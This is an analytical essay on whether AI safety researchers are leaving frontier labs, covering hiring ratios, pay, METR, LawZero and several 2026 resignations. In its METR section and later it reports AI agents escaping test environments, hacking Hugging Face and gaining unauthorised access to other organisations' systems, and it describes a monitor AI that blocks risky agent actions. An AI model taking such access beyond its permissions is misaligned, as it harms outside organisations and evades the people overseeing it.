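SignalFire doesn't say whether it divided each company's departures by its number of engineers, as the phrase "eight times more likely" implies. One of its remarks suggests that it didn't. It called part of the DeepMind result expected because DeepMind's "larger, tenured team is ripe for movement". A larger team would explain a larger number of departures, but not by itself a higher rate.

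If the ratios are counts, this converts them:

ratio of rates = ratio of counts × (engineers at Anthropic ÷ engineers at the other lab)

Suppose OpenAI has 3,000 engineers and Anthropic has 1,000. If 2% of each group leave for the other company in a year, 60 people go to Anthropic and 20 go to OpenAI. That is a ratio of 3 to 1, even though engineers at the two companies are equally likely to move. For the ratio to be 8 to 1, 160 people, or 5.3% of OpenAI's engineers, would have to go to Anthropic, making an OpenAI engineer about 2.7 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer. DeepMind's ratio is 11 to 1. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, each would be 2.2 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer, and the likelihoods would be equal only if DeepMind had 11 times as many.

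This correction may go too far as a measure of what engineers prefer, because a larger company usually has more jobs to fill. Suppose each company hires in proportion to its size and takes people from the other at random. Anthropic would make a third as many hires as OpenAI but draw them from a pool three times as large, so the two flows would be equal. Company size would then explain none of the 8 to 1 ratio. The adjusted figure of 2.7 correctly compares how likely an individual at each company was to move to the other, but the strength of Anthropic's attraction could be anywhere between 2.7 and 8 in this example.

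Either way, engineers were joining Anthropic more often than they were leaving it for these rivals. SignalFire suggested several reasons, including autonomy, flexible work and Claude's popularity among developers, none of which requires an interest in safety.

### Newer figures

SignalFire's next *State of Talent Report* (2026) gives no ratios between labs and no retention rates for them. But *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) includes an analysis by Zeki Data, a British data company. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the preceding 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers of this kind for each one it lost, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

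Zeki's sample suits the question better than a list of engineers does. It covers 20,900 people at ten companies, including research scientists and members of technical staff but not managers or customer-facing staff. The published figures do not separate safety work from capabilities work. Zeki could presumably separate them, because it already sorts people by expertise. It found that 19.2% of those leaving DeepMind specialised in language models and multimodal systems (models that also handle images or sound), compared with 15.6% of those joining. A similar comparison for alignment and interpretability would be far more informative than another ratio between employers.

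The two firms' numbers also conflict. OODA Loop relayed a 2025 SignalFire estimate that Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, while Zeki's figure is 22. As a rough check, Zeki puts the growth of Anthropic's research and engineering staff at about 152% a year, so a team of 100 would add 152 people. During that year, about 7 people would leave at 22 hires per departure, and about 90 would leave at 2.68. Only the first is compatible with 80% of recruits staying for two years. The firms are probably counting different groups over different periods, so it would be a mistake to read the two figures as a rise from 2.68 to 22.

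The growth rates also help correct for company size. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year. If both companies had hired at random from each other while growing at these rates, about 1.6 people would have moved to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI. SignalFire's ratio of 8 to 1 is five times as high.

### Famous arrivals in 2026

John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, announced in June 2026 that he was moving from DeepMind to Anthropic. AlphaFold made AI useful to biologists, so it counts as capabilities work as defined here. The move therefore adds one to net flow if Jumper now works on safety and nothing if he does more science. *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Jumper gave his years at DeepMind and his new employer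 but not his role, so readers can't tell from it which work he will do.

Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed within days. At Google, Adler had most recently worked on AI coding and Pritzel on pretraining, according to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026). They could retrain as alignment researchers, as John Schulman did for a while, but a frontier lab has an obvious use for the skills they already have.

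Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had worked on his own for some years before joining Anthropic in May. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese article on Google's losses, places him on the pretraining team. If that is right, he is doing the most typical kind of capabilities work. He was not leaving a safety job, so his arrival leaves net flow unchanged, but it adds a person to capabilities work and so slightly lowers safety's share.

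The rest of the year's prominent recruits were a mixed group. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) lists Eric Boyd, who ran Microsoft's AI platform; Tim Hughes, who oversaw the building of Meta's data centres; and the economists Anton Korinek and Chad Jones. Jones joined to study AI and economic growth. That research may help society prepare for AI, but it is neither safety nor capabilities work in the sense that matters for a talent drain.

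### What the labs advertise for

Famous hires are a poor sample of a company's recruits. Job advertisements cover less prominent roles. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson analysed these advertisements for the research group Epoch AI in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
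| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Of which helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Anthropic was advertising more than twice as many go-to-market jobs as research jobs. Research made up a larger share of its advertised jobs than of OpenAI's, which fits its image as the more research-minded company, but "research" includes both capabilities and safety work. Anthropic was also recruiting for teams that build reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. One of them, Universes, makes very realistic settings for long tasks. These teams aim to train models in new capabilities.

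So safety research probably accounted for well under 12% of the openings, unless Denain and Hutcheson filed many safety posts under other headings. This is a loose measure of hiring. One advertisement may produce ten recruits or none, as they point out, and a lab can hire someone like Jumper without advertising. The figures also describe vacancies rather than existing staff, whose mix of roles can be very different.

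Some sales-related jobs have engineering titles, such as "forward deployed engineer", for someone who helps customers use AI in their businesses. An engineer who left OpenAI to help banks install Claude might well be counted in a ratio that readers interpret as support for safety. SignalFire found in 2026 that frontier labs had become similar to large technology companies in their proportions of sales, marketing and design staff.

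Shaya Zarkesh's career shows how someone can join a lab for safety and spend their time on something else. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026) reports that Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 because he believed in its mission. He first worked on reinforcement learning for computer use, training a model by trial and error to operate a computer as a person would. He then built up a team that ran the company's internal research infrastructure. The first job was plainly capabilities work, and the second probably served both capabilities and safety researchers. He resigned in 2026 and later wrote in a letter to his former colleagues that he was no longer sure Anthropic's existence made the world better.

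### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence's name refers to both kinds of work. Building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, is capabilities work, and making it safe is safety work. A job there is no better evidence of what a researcher works on than a job at Anthropic.

OpenAI treated the start-up as a competitor for valuable staff. Nolan, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had offered some employees bonuses of more than $2 million, and additional equity worth $20 million or more, to stop them from leaving to join the start-up. Offers that large would make sense for a brilliant pretraining researcher, and perhaps for a brilliant alignment researcher too.

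In 2025 Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta, which Axios cited as one example of labs' struggle to keep people. Anyone who counts each arrival at the company as a gain for safety should count his departure as a loss. If moves are counted by the work people do, his departure is not a loss for safety unless he spent most of his time on safety research.

### The case for a safety-minded lab at the frontier

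Defenders of Anthropic can accept all this and still argue that its capabilities engineers help to make AI safer. Zarkesh's letter describes the founding idea as sincere. The idea was that the world would be safer if the people who built AGI understood the risks and were willing to make sacrifices to reduce them.

Part of the argument is that safety researchers want access to the strongest models, since weaker ones may not show the behaviour that worries them. Unlike most outside evaluators, a lab's own safety team can work on a model during training and examine its internal workings. The team can do this only if others at the lab have built a model worth studying, so the pretraining team contributes indirectly to safety work.

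The other part concerns norms. A company that competes at the frontier can try out precautions, such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and show rivals and governments that a business can survive them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic will let these evaluators in whether or not its rivals do. Zarkesh, though now a critic, thinks competitors have at last begun to listen to Anthropic's warnings about AI risk.

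But Anthropic is also one more company in the race, and in the economic model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies put more effort into speed when they have more competitors. Harsher critics say that Anthropic's safety research has not been nearly valuable enough to make up for the time everyone has lost because of its models. Assessing that claim requires guessing how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic behind them. ChatGPT would probably have set off a race anyway, but a third strong competitor must have added some pressure.

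Another problem is that any lab can use the argument for being at the frontier. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, an Anthropic researcher posting in a personal capacity, on why companies keep building a technology that their own staff think could cause human extinction. Marks blamed commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. Each company can sincerely see the others as less responsible, which gives all of them a reason to speed up. Zarkesh writes that this happened at Anthropic, where staff came to need a low opinion of OpenAI. He adds that any decision that might leave the company behind was very hard to get approved, while reasons to relax a safety standard were easy to find.

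The objection about competition is stronger against founding Anthropic than against an individual engineer's move there from OpenAI. That move slows one frontier lab somewhat and speeds up another, whereas someone who arrives from outside the frontier labs, as Karpathy did, adds to their combined speed. The benefits of an individual move are also smaller than those of founding the company, since one more pretraining engineer has little effect on Anthropic's influence over industry norms.

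These arguments concern Anthropic's effect on the world, which a count of researchers' work doesn't measure. Anyone who credits Anthropic's capabilities staff with part of the safety work they make possible should also hold them partly responsible for the acceleration. It seems better to leave both out of the count and argue about them openly.

### The narrower promise to delay

Anthropic's ability to set norms depends partly on whether it would ever hold back a model that looked too dangerous. It had long promised to delay such a model, but in 2026 it narrowed the promise. According to an Axios report reproduced in *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, Anthropic now says it will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

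The promise now depends on Anthropic's position in the race. If Anthropic is well ahead and a model could pose a catastrophic risk, it should wait. If a rival is close behind or in front, Anthropic may continue. When several labs are nearly level, a promise like this wouldn't stop any of them, because none has a significant lead. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has such a lead.

The condition has some merit, because if a competitor is about to build an equally dangerous model, a delay by Anthropic alone may do little to reduce the danger and may leave the less careful company in front. The same thinking appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own because it thinks that slowing works only across the whole industry. Its core business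 plan is recursive self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without this. A company has reasons to sound hard-headed to investors, and Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Even so, it would be surprising if Anthropic did not mean to follow the plan it described.

Zarkesh writes that the company's staff at first seriously argued over whether to do capabilities research at all. Later the policy was to keep up with the frontier without advancing it, and by the time he wrote, people at the company saw recursive self-improvement as a goal worth pursuing. This is one disillusioned former employee's account, but it matches the direction of the published policy.

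## Leaving for an independent organisation, or for no safety job

A researcher who doubts that any frontier lab will show restraint has little reason to move to another one. In 2026, some of the people who resigned went to independent safety organisations, and others left without taking a safety job. News reports tend to list them together, although a safety researcher who joins an evaluator is still doing safety work, and a pretraining researcher who simply resigns has not moved into it.

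### Joe Benton and Josh Engels

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In his essay explaining the move, Benton argues that society should consider managing how fast AI capabilities improve, and that even holding progress to its present pace could be a win. He is optimistic that engineers can build the technical mechanisms for this. He thinks political will is missing, as is legal protection for companies, which would risk antitrust liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together.

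He doubts that the political will can develop while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He therefore wants to show that independent checks are possible. He also thinks the public should demand more disclosure about the pace of progress, stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, and safety frameworks that outsiders assess against minimum standards.

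Benton does not mean this as a complaint about his old team. He describes many safety researchers at AI companies as people who want to do good but feel trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. He does think luck was part of the reason Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's worst one.

Josh Engels moved from Google to METR at about the same time. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that both men were going into independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems. Details of Engels's reasons are harder to find. He had published interpretability research before the move, so his old job was probably safety work too.

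Benton left more than a week before another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in public. Coxon's resignation only led Benton to publish his reasons sooner than he had planned. Because that report came out three days after Coxon resigned, readers could wrongly infer from its headline that Coxon set off a wave of departures.

### What METR does, and who controls the work

METR tests AI models and studies what goes wrong with them. Its best-known measurement is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's researchers assemble a set of tasks, mostly in software, and work out how long skilled people take over each one. They then have the model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

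chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. For a model with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 1, the chance would be 67% on a four-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour one.

This is a measurement of capability, and a lab could use a high figure to advertise its model. But collecting it is safety work, because METR does so to judge when a model might be able to do dangerous things on its own, such as long stretches of unsupervised AI research.

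METR also investigates incidents. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the open internet during an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR published an investigation in August. Daniel Kokotajlo later testified that OpenAI took days to find out about the hack (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*).

Anthropic had similar trouble. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Anthropic had already identified three such cases when it found a fourth, dating from January, in August while assembling material to share with METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and said it found nothing else as serious.

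Anthropic's staff found the January case while preparing for an outside reader, which is a small piece of evidence for Benton's view of independent checks, though they could presumably have found it without METR. The episode also shows how much METR depends on the companies, since Anthropic did the searching and assembled the material.

Benton made an employer switch, and Engels probably did too, so neither move changes net flow. The moves do change who controls the work. A lab can decide which risks its safety staff study, whether they may publish their findings, and whether an alarming result delays a product. METR chooses its own questions and publishes its own conclusions, but it can't make a lab delay a model, and it needs the lab's permission to test an unreleased one.

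METR's appeal therefore depends on what a researcher thinks has gone wrong. Someone who thinks that labs do decent safety research but that the public can't verify it has a good reason to go, while someone who needs to study a model's internal workings during training has a good reason to stay at a lab. When Benton and Engels moved, the labs lost two safety researchers and METR gained two, so the total number in the field didn't change.

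### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, is trying to recruit lab employees to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025. In an open letter to people at the frontier labs, Bengio (2026) describes its purpose as building AI that is safe by design, won't scheme (hide its real aims from the people who oversee it) and will respect human safety instructions.

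Bengio's approach centres on Scientist AI, his term for a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. It could act as a guard on ordinary AI agents, estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that chance exceeded a set limit.

LawZero is trying to build advanced AI, but unlike the safety-branded labs, it sells no frontier model and would presumably regard a more useful but no safer system as a failure. By the test applied earlier to individual projects, an engineer who trains models there does safety work, even if the daily tasks resemble pretraining at OpenAI. This would be harder to defend if LawZero started competing for customers. Bengio writes that it answers to no shareholders and is racing to avoid a catastrophic loss of control.

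In October 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero, and Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more. On the rough assumption that each researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing power, $200 million would support 40 people for five years. That would be a substantial addition to independent safety research, even compared with UK AISI's technical staff of more than 100.

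Funding for posts doesn't show where the hires will come from. Each person LawZero hires from a lab's pretraining team adds one to the net flow into safety work, while hiring academics who already work on safety leaves it unchanged. LawZero may be better placed to hire from pretraining teams than an organisation that only tests models, because it needs people who know how to train them. Bengio argues that anyone who truly puts safety first should leave the frontier labs, though he grants that those who stay have far more access to information. It isn't clear how many lab employees have taken up his invitation.

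### The short list of documented switches

Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, himself moved from capabilities work to safety work. He writes that for a long time he minimised his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. When ChatGPT came out, he decided to devote himself to reducing the risks of AI. But he made the switch before LawZero existed, and he wasn't leaving a frontier lab.

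The table lists the best-documented moves into independent organisations and public bodies, including some from before 2026.

| Person | Old role | Destination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joe Benton** | Anthropic's safety team | METR | Safety to safety |
| **Josh Engels** | Research at Google, probably interpretability | METR | Probably safety to safety |
| **William Saunders** | Safety research at OpenAI | METR | Safety to safety |
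| **Paul Christiano** | Led OpenAI's main alignment team | Alignment Research Center, which he founded | Safety to safety |
| **Geoffrey Irving** | Safety research at Google DeepMind | UK AISI | Safety to safety |
| **Collin Burns** | Technical staff at Anthropic, probably on safety | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, briefly | Probably safety to safety |
| **Yoshua Bengio** | University research on deep learning | LawZero, which he founded | Switch into safety, before LawZero |

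There are few of these cases, and none is a clear switch from a capabilities job at a frontier lab. John Schulman, the best example of such a switch in 2024, went to Anthropic. The table also includes nobody from Redwood Research, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) or Transluce (which builds tools for examining models).

Capabilities researchers may join these organisations without any press coverage. Reporters cover people who were already prominent or who resigned with a public warning, and safety researchers are more likely to give such a warning. An engineer who spent three years making a lab's training code run faster and then quietly joined METR would probably appear only on METR's staff page, where a biography might name the old employer without describing the job.

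Unrecorded moves into safety could easily outnumber the well-known ones. If one in ten of UK AISI's technical staff had come from capabilities posts, that would be at least ten such moves, compared with perhaps one among the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024. Independent organisations could find out with a short survey asking staff what they did in the year before they joined.

There are also reasons to think the true number is modest. Much of what a pretraining specialist knows is useful only with a great deal of computing power, and most nonprofits can't afford that or match the labs' pay.

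### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a pretraining researcher, left the industry. If he had gone to METR instead, he would clearly have added to the number of people working on safety.

He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, most of it at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. A ratio like SignalFire's would count his earlier move from OpenAI to Anthropic in Anthropic's favour, though he did pretraining research at both.

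On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) summarised him as saying that the companies cared more about beating each other and global competitors than about safety.

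Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. According to Coxon, researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also objected to private companies making decisions about this technology alone.

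Coxon told Time, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that there was an atmosphere "of almost resignation" at work. People had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Coxon's account resembles Benton's description of safety researchers who feel trapped. The two worked on different things at Anthropic, so the similarity makes both accounts more credible, though Benton had read Coxon's posts before he wrote his essay.

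Coxon gave up money to leave. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their stock vests, so he left two months too early to receive any. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of the same thing, although he kept his equity in OpenAI. That stake gave him a financial reason to attack Anthropic, and his motives would be open to question if he had attacked Anthropic alone.

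He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He added that people inside the company sometimes seemed too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped justify pushing ahead.

This is in slight tension with the statement that neither company was acting responsibly. The two are compatible if a company can follow its own safety procedures and still be building something that nobody knows how to control. But Coxon did not say in September that Anthropic had broken its safety rules, so citing him as a witness to that overstates his claim.

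His later testimony, to the New York City Council on 5 October, was harsher. He said the companies had a start-up mindset of moving fast and fixing things afterwards. According to Stan, he also said that AI now wrote most of their code and that staff no longer checked it very carefully. That sounds much more like cutting corners. But he was talking about the labs in general, and he had spent far longer at OpenAI than at Anthropic, so it is hard to know how much of the criticism applies to each.

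Coxon appeared at the hearing voluntarily. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to come. By then, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) was describing him as a leading voice for regulation.

Coxon had not settled on a new job when he spoke to Time in September. He said that the AI Futures Project inspired him. Kokotajlo started the organisation after leaving OpenAI, and it is best known for AI 2027, a detailed forecast of how superintelligence might arrive. Coxon hoped to do something similar, "communicating to people what the world will look like".

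Whether such a job would be safety work depends on what he did in it. Research into how AI might cause a catastrophe is close to risk assessment. Explaining other people's forecasts to the public is advocacy, which may be valuable but isn't research or evaluation. Coxon's departure counts as an exit unless he takes a research post of this kind, which would make it a switch into safety.

### The colleague who agreed and stayed

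Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and used to manage Benton, replied to Coxon on X the next day. He agreed that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

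This is a striking admission from the person in charge of that research. It confirms Coxon's report of what people inside the company believe, which Hubinger would probably know. It doesn't confirm that Anthropic is irresponsible, and Hubinger's remark that the company is trying its best suggests otherwise. The 10% is a personal estimate, and nobody has a good method for checking such numbers.

Coxon, Benton and Hubinger all think that AI poses a serious risk of human extinction and that the industry isn't ready, but one left AI research, one moved to an evaluator and one stayed at Anthropic. So a high estimate of the danger can't by itself explain why people resign. Their views about where they can do good and what they are willing to be part of must also matter.

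### What an exit does to the balance of labour

How a resignation affects the balance between safety and capabilities work depends on the job the person leaves. Suppose labs and independent organisations together have 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, and nobody fills the empty posts.

| What happens | Safety staff | Capabilities staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 100 | 900 | 10.00% |
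| A pretraining researcher resigns and takes no new job | 100 | 899 | 10.01% |
| A pretraining researcher joins METR to work on safety | 101 | 899 | 10.10% |
| A lab's safety researcher joins METR | 100 | 900 | 10.00% |
| A safety researcher resigns and takes no new job | 99 | 900 | 9.91% |

Like the first of these resignations, Coxon's exit removes one person from capabilities work and adds nobody to safety work. The safety share rises, but only by a tenth as much as it would have if he had joined METR.

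When a safety researcher leaves the field, safety's share of researchers falls about nine times as much as an exit like Coxon's raises it. Nine pretraining researchers would then have to resign to restore the original 10%, leaving 99 safety researchers out of 990. Net flow leaves out exits, so it doesn't count this loss. A list of resignations over AI risk could therefore look like good news for safety while the field was losing safety researchers.

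Alex Turner's departure from Google DeepMind may be an example. Turner researched alignment there and explained his reasons for leaving in a July 2026 essay. According to Stan, Turner told the New York hearing that he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. He had sent DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for the contract's terms and for ways to oversee the work, but Google signed before its senior policy staff had finished their review. If Turner continues his research elsewhere, the field loses nothing. If he has stopped, his exit outweighs Coxon's in this comparison, though it attracted much less attention.

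Coxon's case has some bearing on the claim about causes. He said he quit because of the pressure to win, combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor. If so, competition between labs led an experienced pretraining researcher to leave capabilities work at Anthropic, which is the opposite of what the drain claim describes. But this is one case, and the same pressure may be driving safety researchers out as well.

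### Public influence

The argument that Coxon's resignation matters rests mostly on its effect on other people. MPR News reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). One person can account for several views, but the audience was still far larger than Leike's.

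Coxon's large audience had little to do with the novelty of his message. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier times since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same thing. He attributes the larger response this time to the reach of the posts and the political climate. A researcher considering resigning to be heard therefore has little reason to expect as large an audience. Even if Coxon's was the only one of five such warnings to spread this widely, the real odds are probably worse than one in five, because most resignations that went unnoticed have been forgotten.

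Public attention could eventually add to safety work. Bengio used Coxon's words in his appeal to lab employees, and some of them may apply to LawZero because of it. The New York council was considering ten bills at the time of the hearing, and one proposal would create work for evaluators by requiring third parties to validate some AI systems before anyone deployed them in the city. But lawmakers had other witnesses and other reasons to act, so it would be hard to credit Coxon with any particular job. Comparing the number of applications to METR and LawZero before and after 8 September would measure Coxon's effect more directly.

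The boldest claim about Coxon's influence is that it extended to the heads of the labs. Within days of his resignation, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, Izaguirre reports. Paddo quotes Amodei's response to Coxon: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Coxon's posts may well have affected when and how Amodei spoke.

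The order of events doesn't show that Coxon caused the calls. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and had paused some of their evaluations. Anthropic had also recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. The chiefs could have been preparing their statements for weeks. It is also hard to separate his effect on the public from theirs. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's posts and that the chiefs' calls then increased it further.

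Good evidence that a call was coming anyway would be a draft dated before 8 September, while an account from someone who saw a chief executive change course that week would support Coxon's influence. Without either, he seems likely to have had some effect on the timing but unlikely to have been the main cause, since three rival companies had much larger interests at stake than their response to one former employee. The calls had not yet led to a slowdown. Bengio complained in October that the chief executives were not acting as if they believed they had a choice, and according to paddo, Amodei expressed agreement and then set out a plan to keep building.

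## What pay and conviction each contribute to these moves

Joe Benton and Josh Engels left companies that pay partly in shares for a nonprofit that has no shares to give. Critics of the drain claim can build an argument on moves like theirs:

1. Some researchers take safety jobs that pay less than they could earn at a frontier lab.
2. So pay does not decide where researchers work.
3. So competition for researchers, which raises their pay, does not drain safety work.

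Some researchers do put their convictions ahead of pay, but it doesn't follow that higher pay draws no one away from safety work. Suppose 100 safety researchers each have a price, meaning the smallest rise in yearly pay that would get them to switch to capabilities work, and these prices are spread evenly from zero to $5 million. If labs offer all of them an extra $500,000 a year, ten switch. If competition pushes the offer up to $2 million, 40 switch. The other 60 have turned down an extra $2 million a year for the sake of their work, and any of them could be the subject of a news story, even though 40 of their colleagues have left.

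The third step has its own problem, because labs compete for researchers on more than pay. Axios reports that top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. A safety researcher with no interest in money could still join a capabilities team that offered more computing power.

This argument fails, but that doesn't prove the causal claim. Supporters of the claim need to show that labs offer higher pay for capabilities work than for safety work, and that safety researchers accept the capabilities offers.

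### What labs and nonprofits pay

Meta made the best-known offers in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported packages of up to $300 million over four years for top researchers. OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, says Meta made at least ten very large offers to OpenAI staff, the biggest worth more than $100 million in the first year, with that year's shares vesting immediately. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had built a chatbot at the Allen Institute for AI, reportedly got $250 million over four years, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). A year earlier, Lazzaro had put the highest reported packages at $10 million.

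Few people received offers this large. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counts at least 16 scientists and engineers whom Meta hired from other companies, ten of them from OpenAI, and says that none of the ten was offered $300 million. The recruits it names had worked on ChatGPT, image and speech recognition, and Google's models. The figures are therefore good evidence of a bidding war over capabilities researchers, but they don't show that anyone bid this much for safety staff.

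Fortune (2025) relayed a post by an investor who had heard of three cases in which Meta lost a candidate to OpenAI or Anthropic despite its huge offers. Dario Amodei said several Anthropic employees had turned Meta down too, though *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) also reports that at least two engineers left Anthropic for Meta.

Conviction may explain the refusals, but staying at Anthropic also proved lucrative. The company listed its shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy a share at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91. The average option was therefore worth about $80 at the listing price.

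Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million per employee. Early hires raise that average. Cameron cites an estimate that at most 2,800 of about 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million, which suggests that a typical holding is nearer $10 million than $44 million. Researchers who refused Meta in 2025 could reasonably have hoped for similar wealth, so their refusals don't show that money was unimportant to them.

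The pay gap between METR, an independent safety organisation, and an AI lab is almost entirely equity. METR (2026) advertises technical posts with base salaries from $285,548 to $503,116, and is open to paying exceptional researchers much more. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI labs. That seems fair, because *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers between $320,000 and $405,000 before shares. Other nonprofits can pay much less, with some research posts under $200,000.

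### The yearly cost of moving to METR

An engineer in the middle of each salary range would earn $362,500 at Anthropic and $394,332 at METR. If Anthropic also granted this engineer $2 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years, that would add $500,000 a year. The grant size is an assumption, but a plausible one, since Jackson reports that Microsoft was offering top engineers nearly $2 million in stock when they joined.

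yearly pay given up = lab salary + shares vesting that year − nonprofit salary

= $362,500 + $500,000 − $394,332 = $468,168

The engineer gives up about 54% of their pay at Anthropic. This figure depends heavily on the share price and on which job the engineer could have had instead.

| Job given up for METR | Yearly pay in that job | Yearly pay given up |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, shares become worthless** | $362,500 | None (METR pays $31,832 more) |
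| **Anthropic, shares keep their value** | $862,500 | $468,168 |
| **Anthropic, shares double in value** | $1,362,500 | $968,168 |
| **Meta, $300 million over four years** | $75 million | About $74.6 million |

The cost of moving also depends on how much of a researcher's stock grant has vested. Jacob Coxon gave up all of his Anthropic stock, whereas a colleague whose shares have all vested would lose only future grants.

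### Stern's study of scientists' job offers

Employers have to pay more to fill a dangerous or dull job and can pay less for one that people value for its own sake. Economists call this difference in pay a compensating wage differential.

The differential is hard to measure because the most able people tend to get both higher pay and more attractive work. Comparing salaries across scientists might therefore make interesting jobs appear to pay better. Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing several job offers made to the same person.

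Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre. They reported the baseline salary in each offer and how far the employer would let them work like academic scientists, for example by publishing their discoveries or continuing their own research. The sample included 164 offers to 66 people who had received more than one, according to the lecture notes by Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*. In simplified form, Stern estimated

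log(salary) = personal level + b × scientific freedom + other features of the job.

The personal level is a separate number for each biologist. It accounts for anything that raises or lowers all of one person's offers, including talent that employers could see but Stern could not. With the personal level included, b was about −0.19, so an offer with more scientific freedom paid roughly 17% less, which Williams rounds to 20%. A biologist with a $100,000 offer from a company that restricted publishing could expect about $83,000 from one that encouraged it. The discount remained when Stern left out academic jobs, but disappeared when he left out the personal level.

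Stern's model also explains why work that people love does not always pay less. In the model, the wage is

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ)S.

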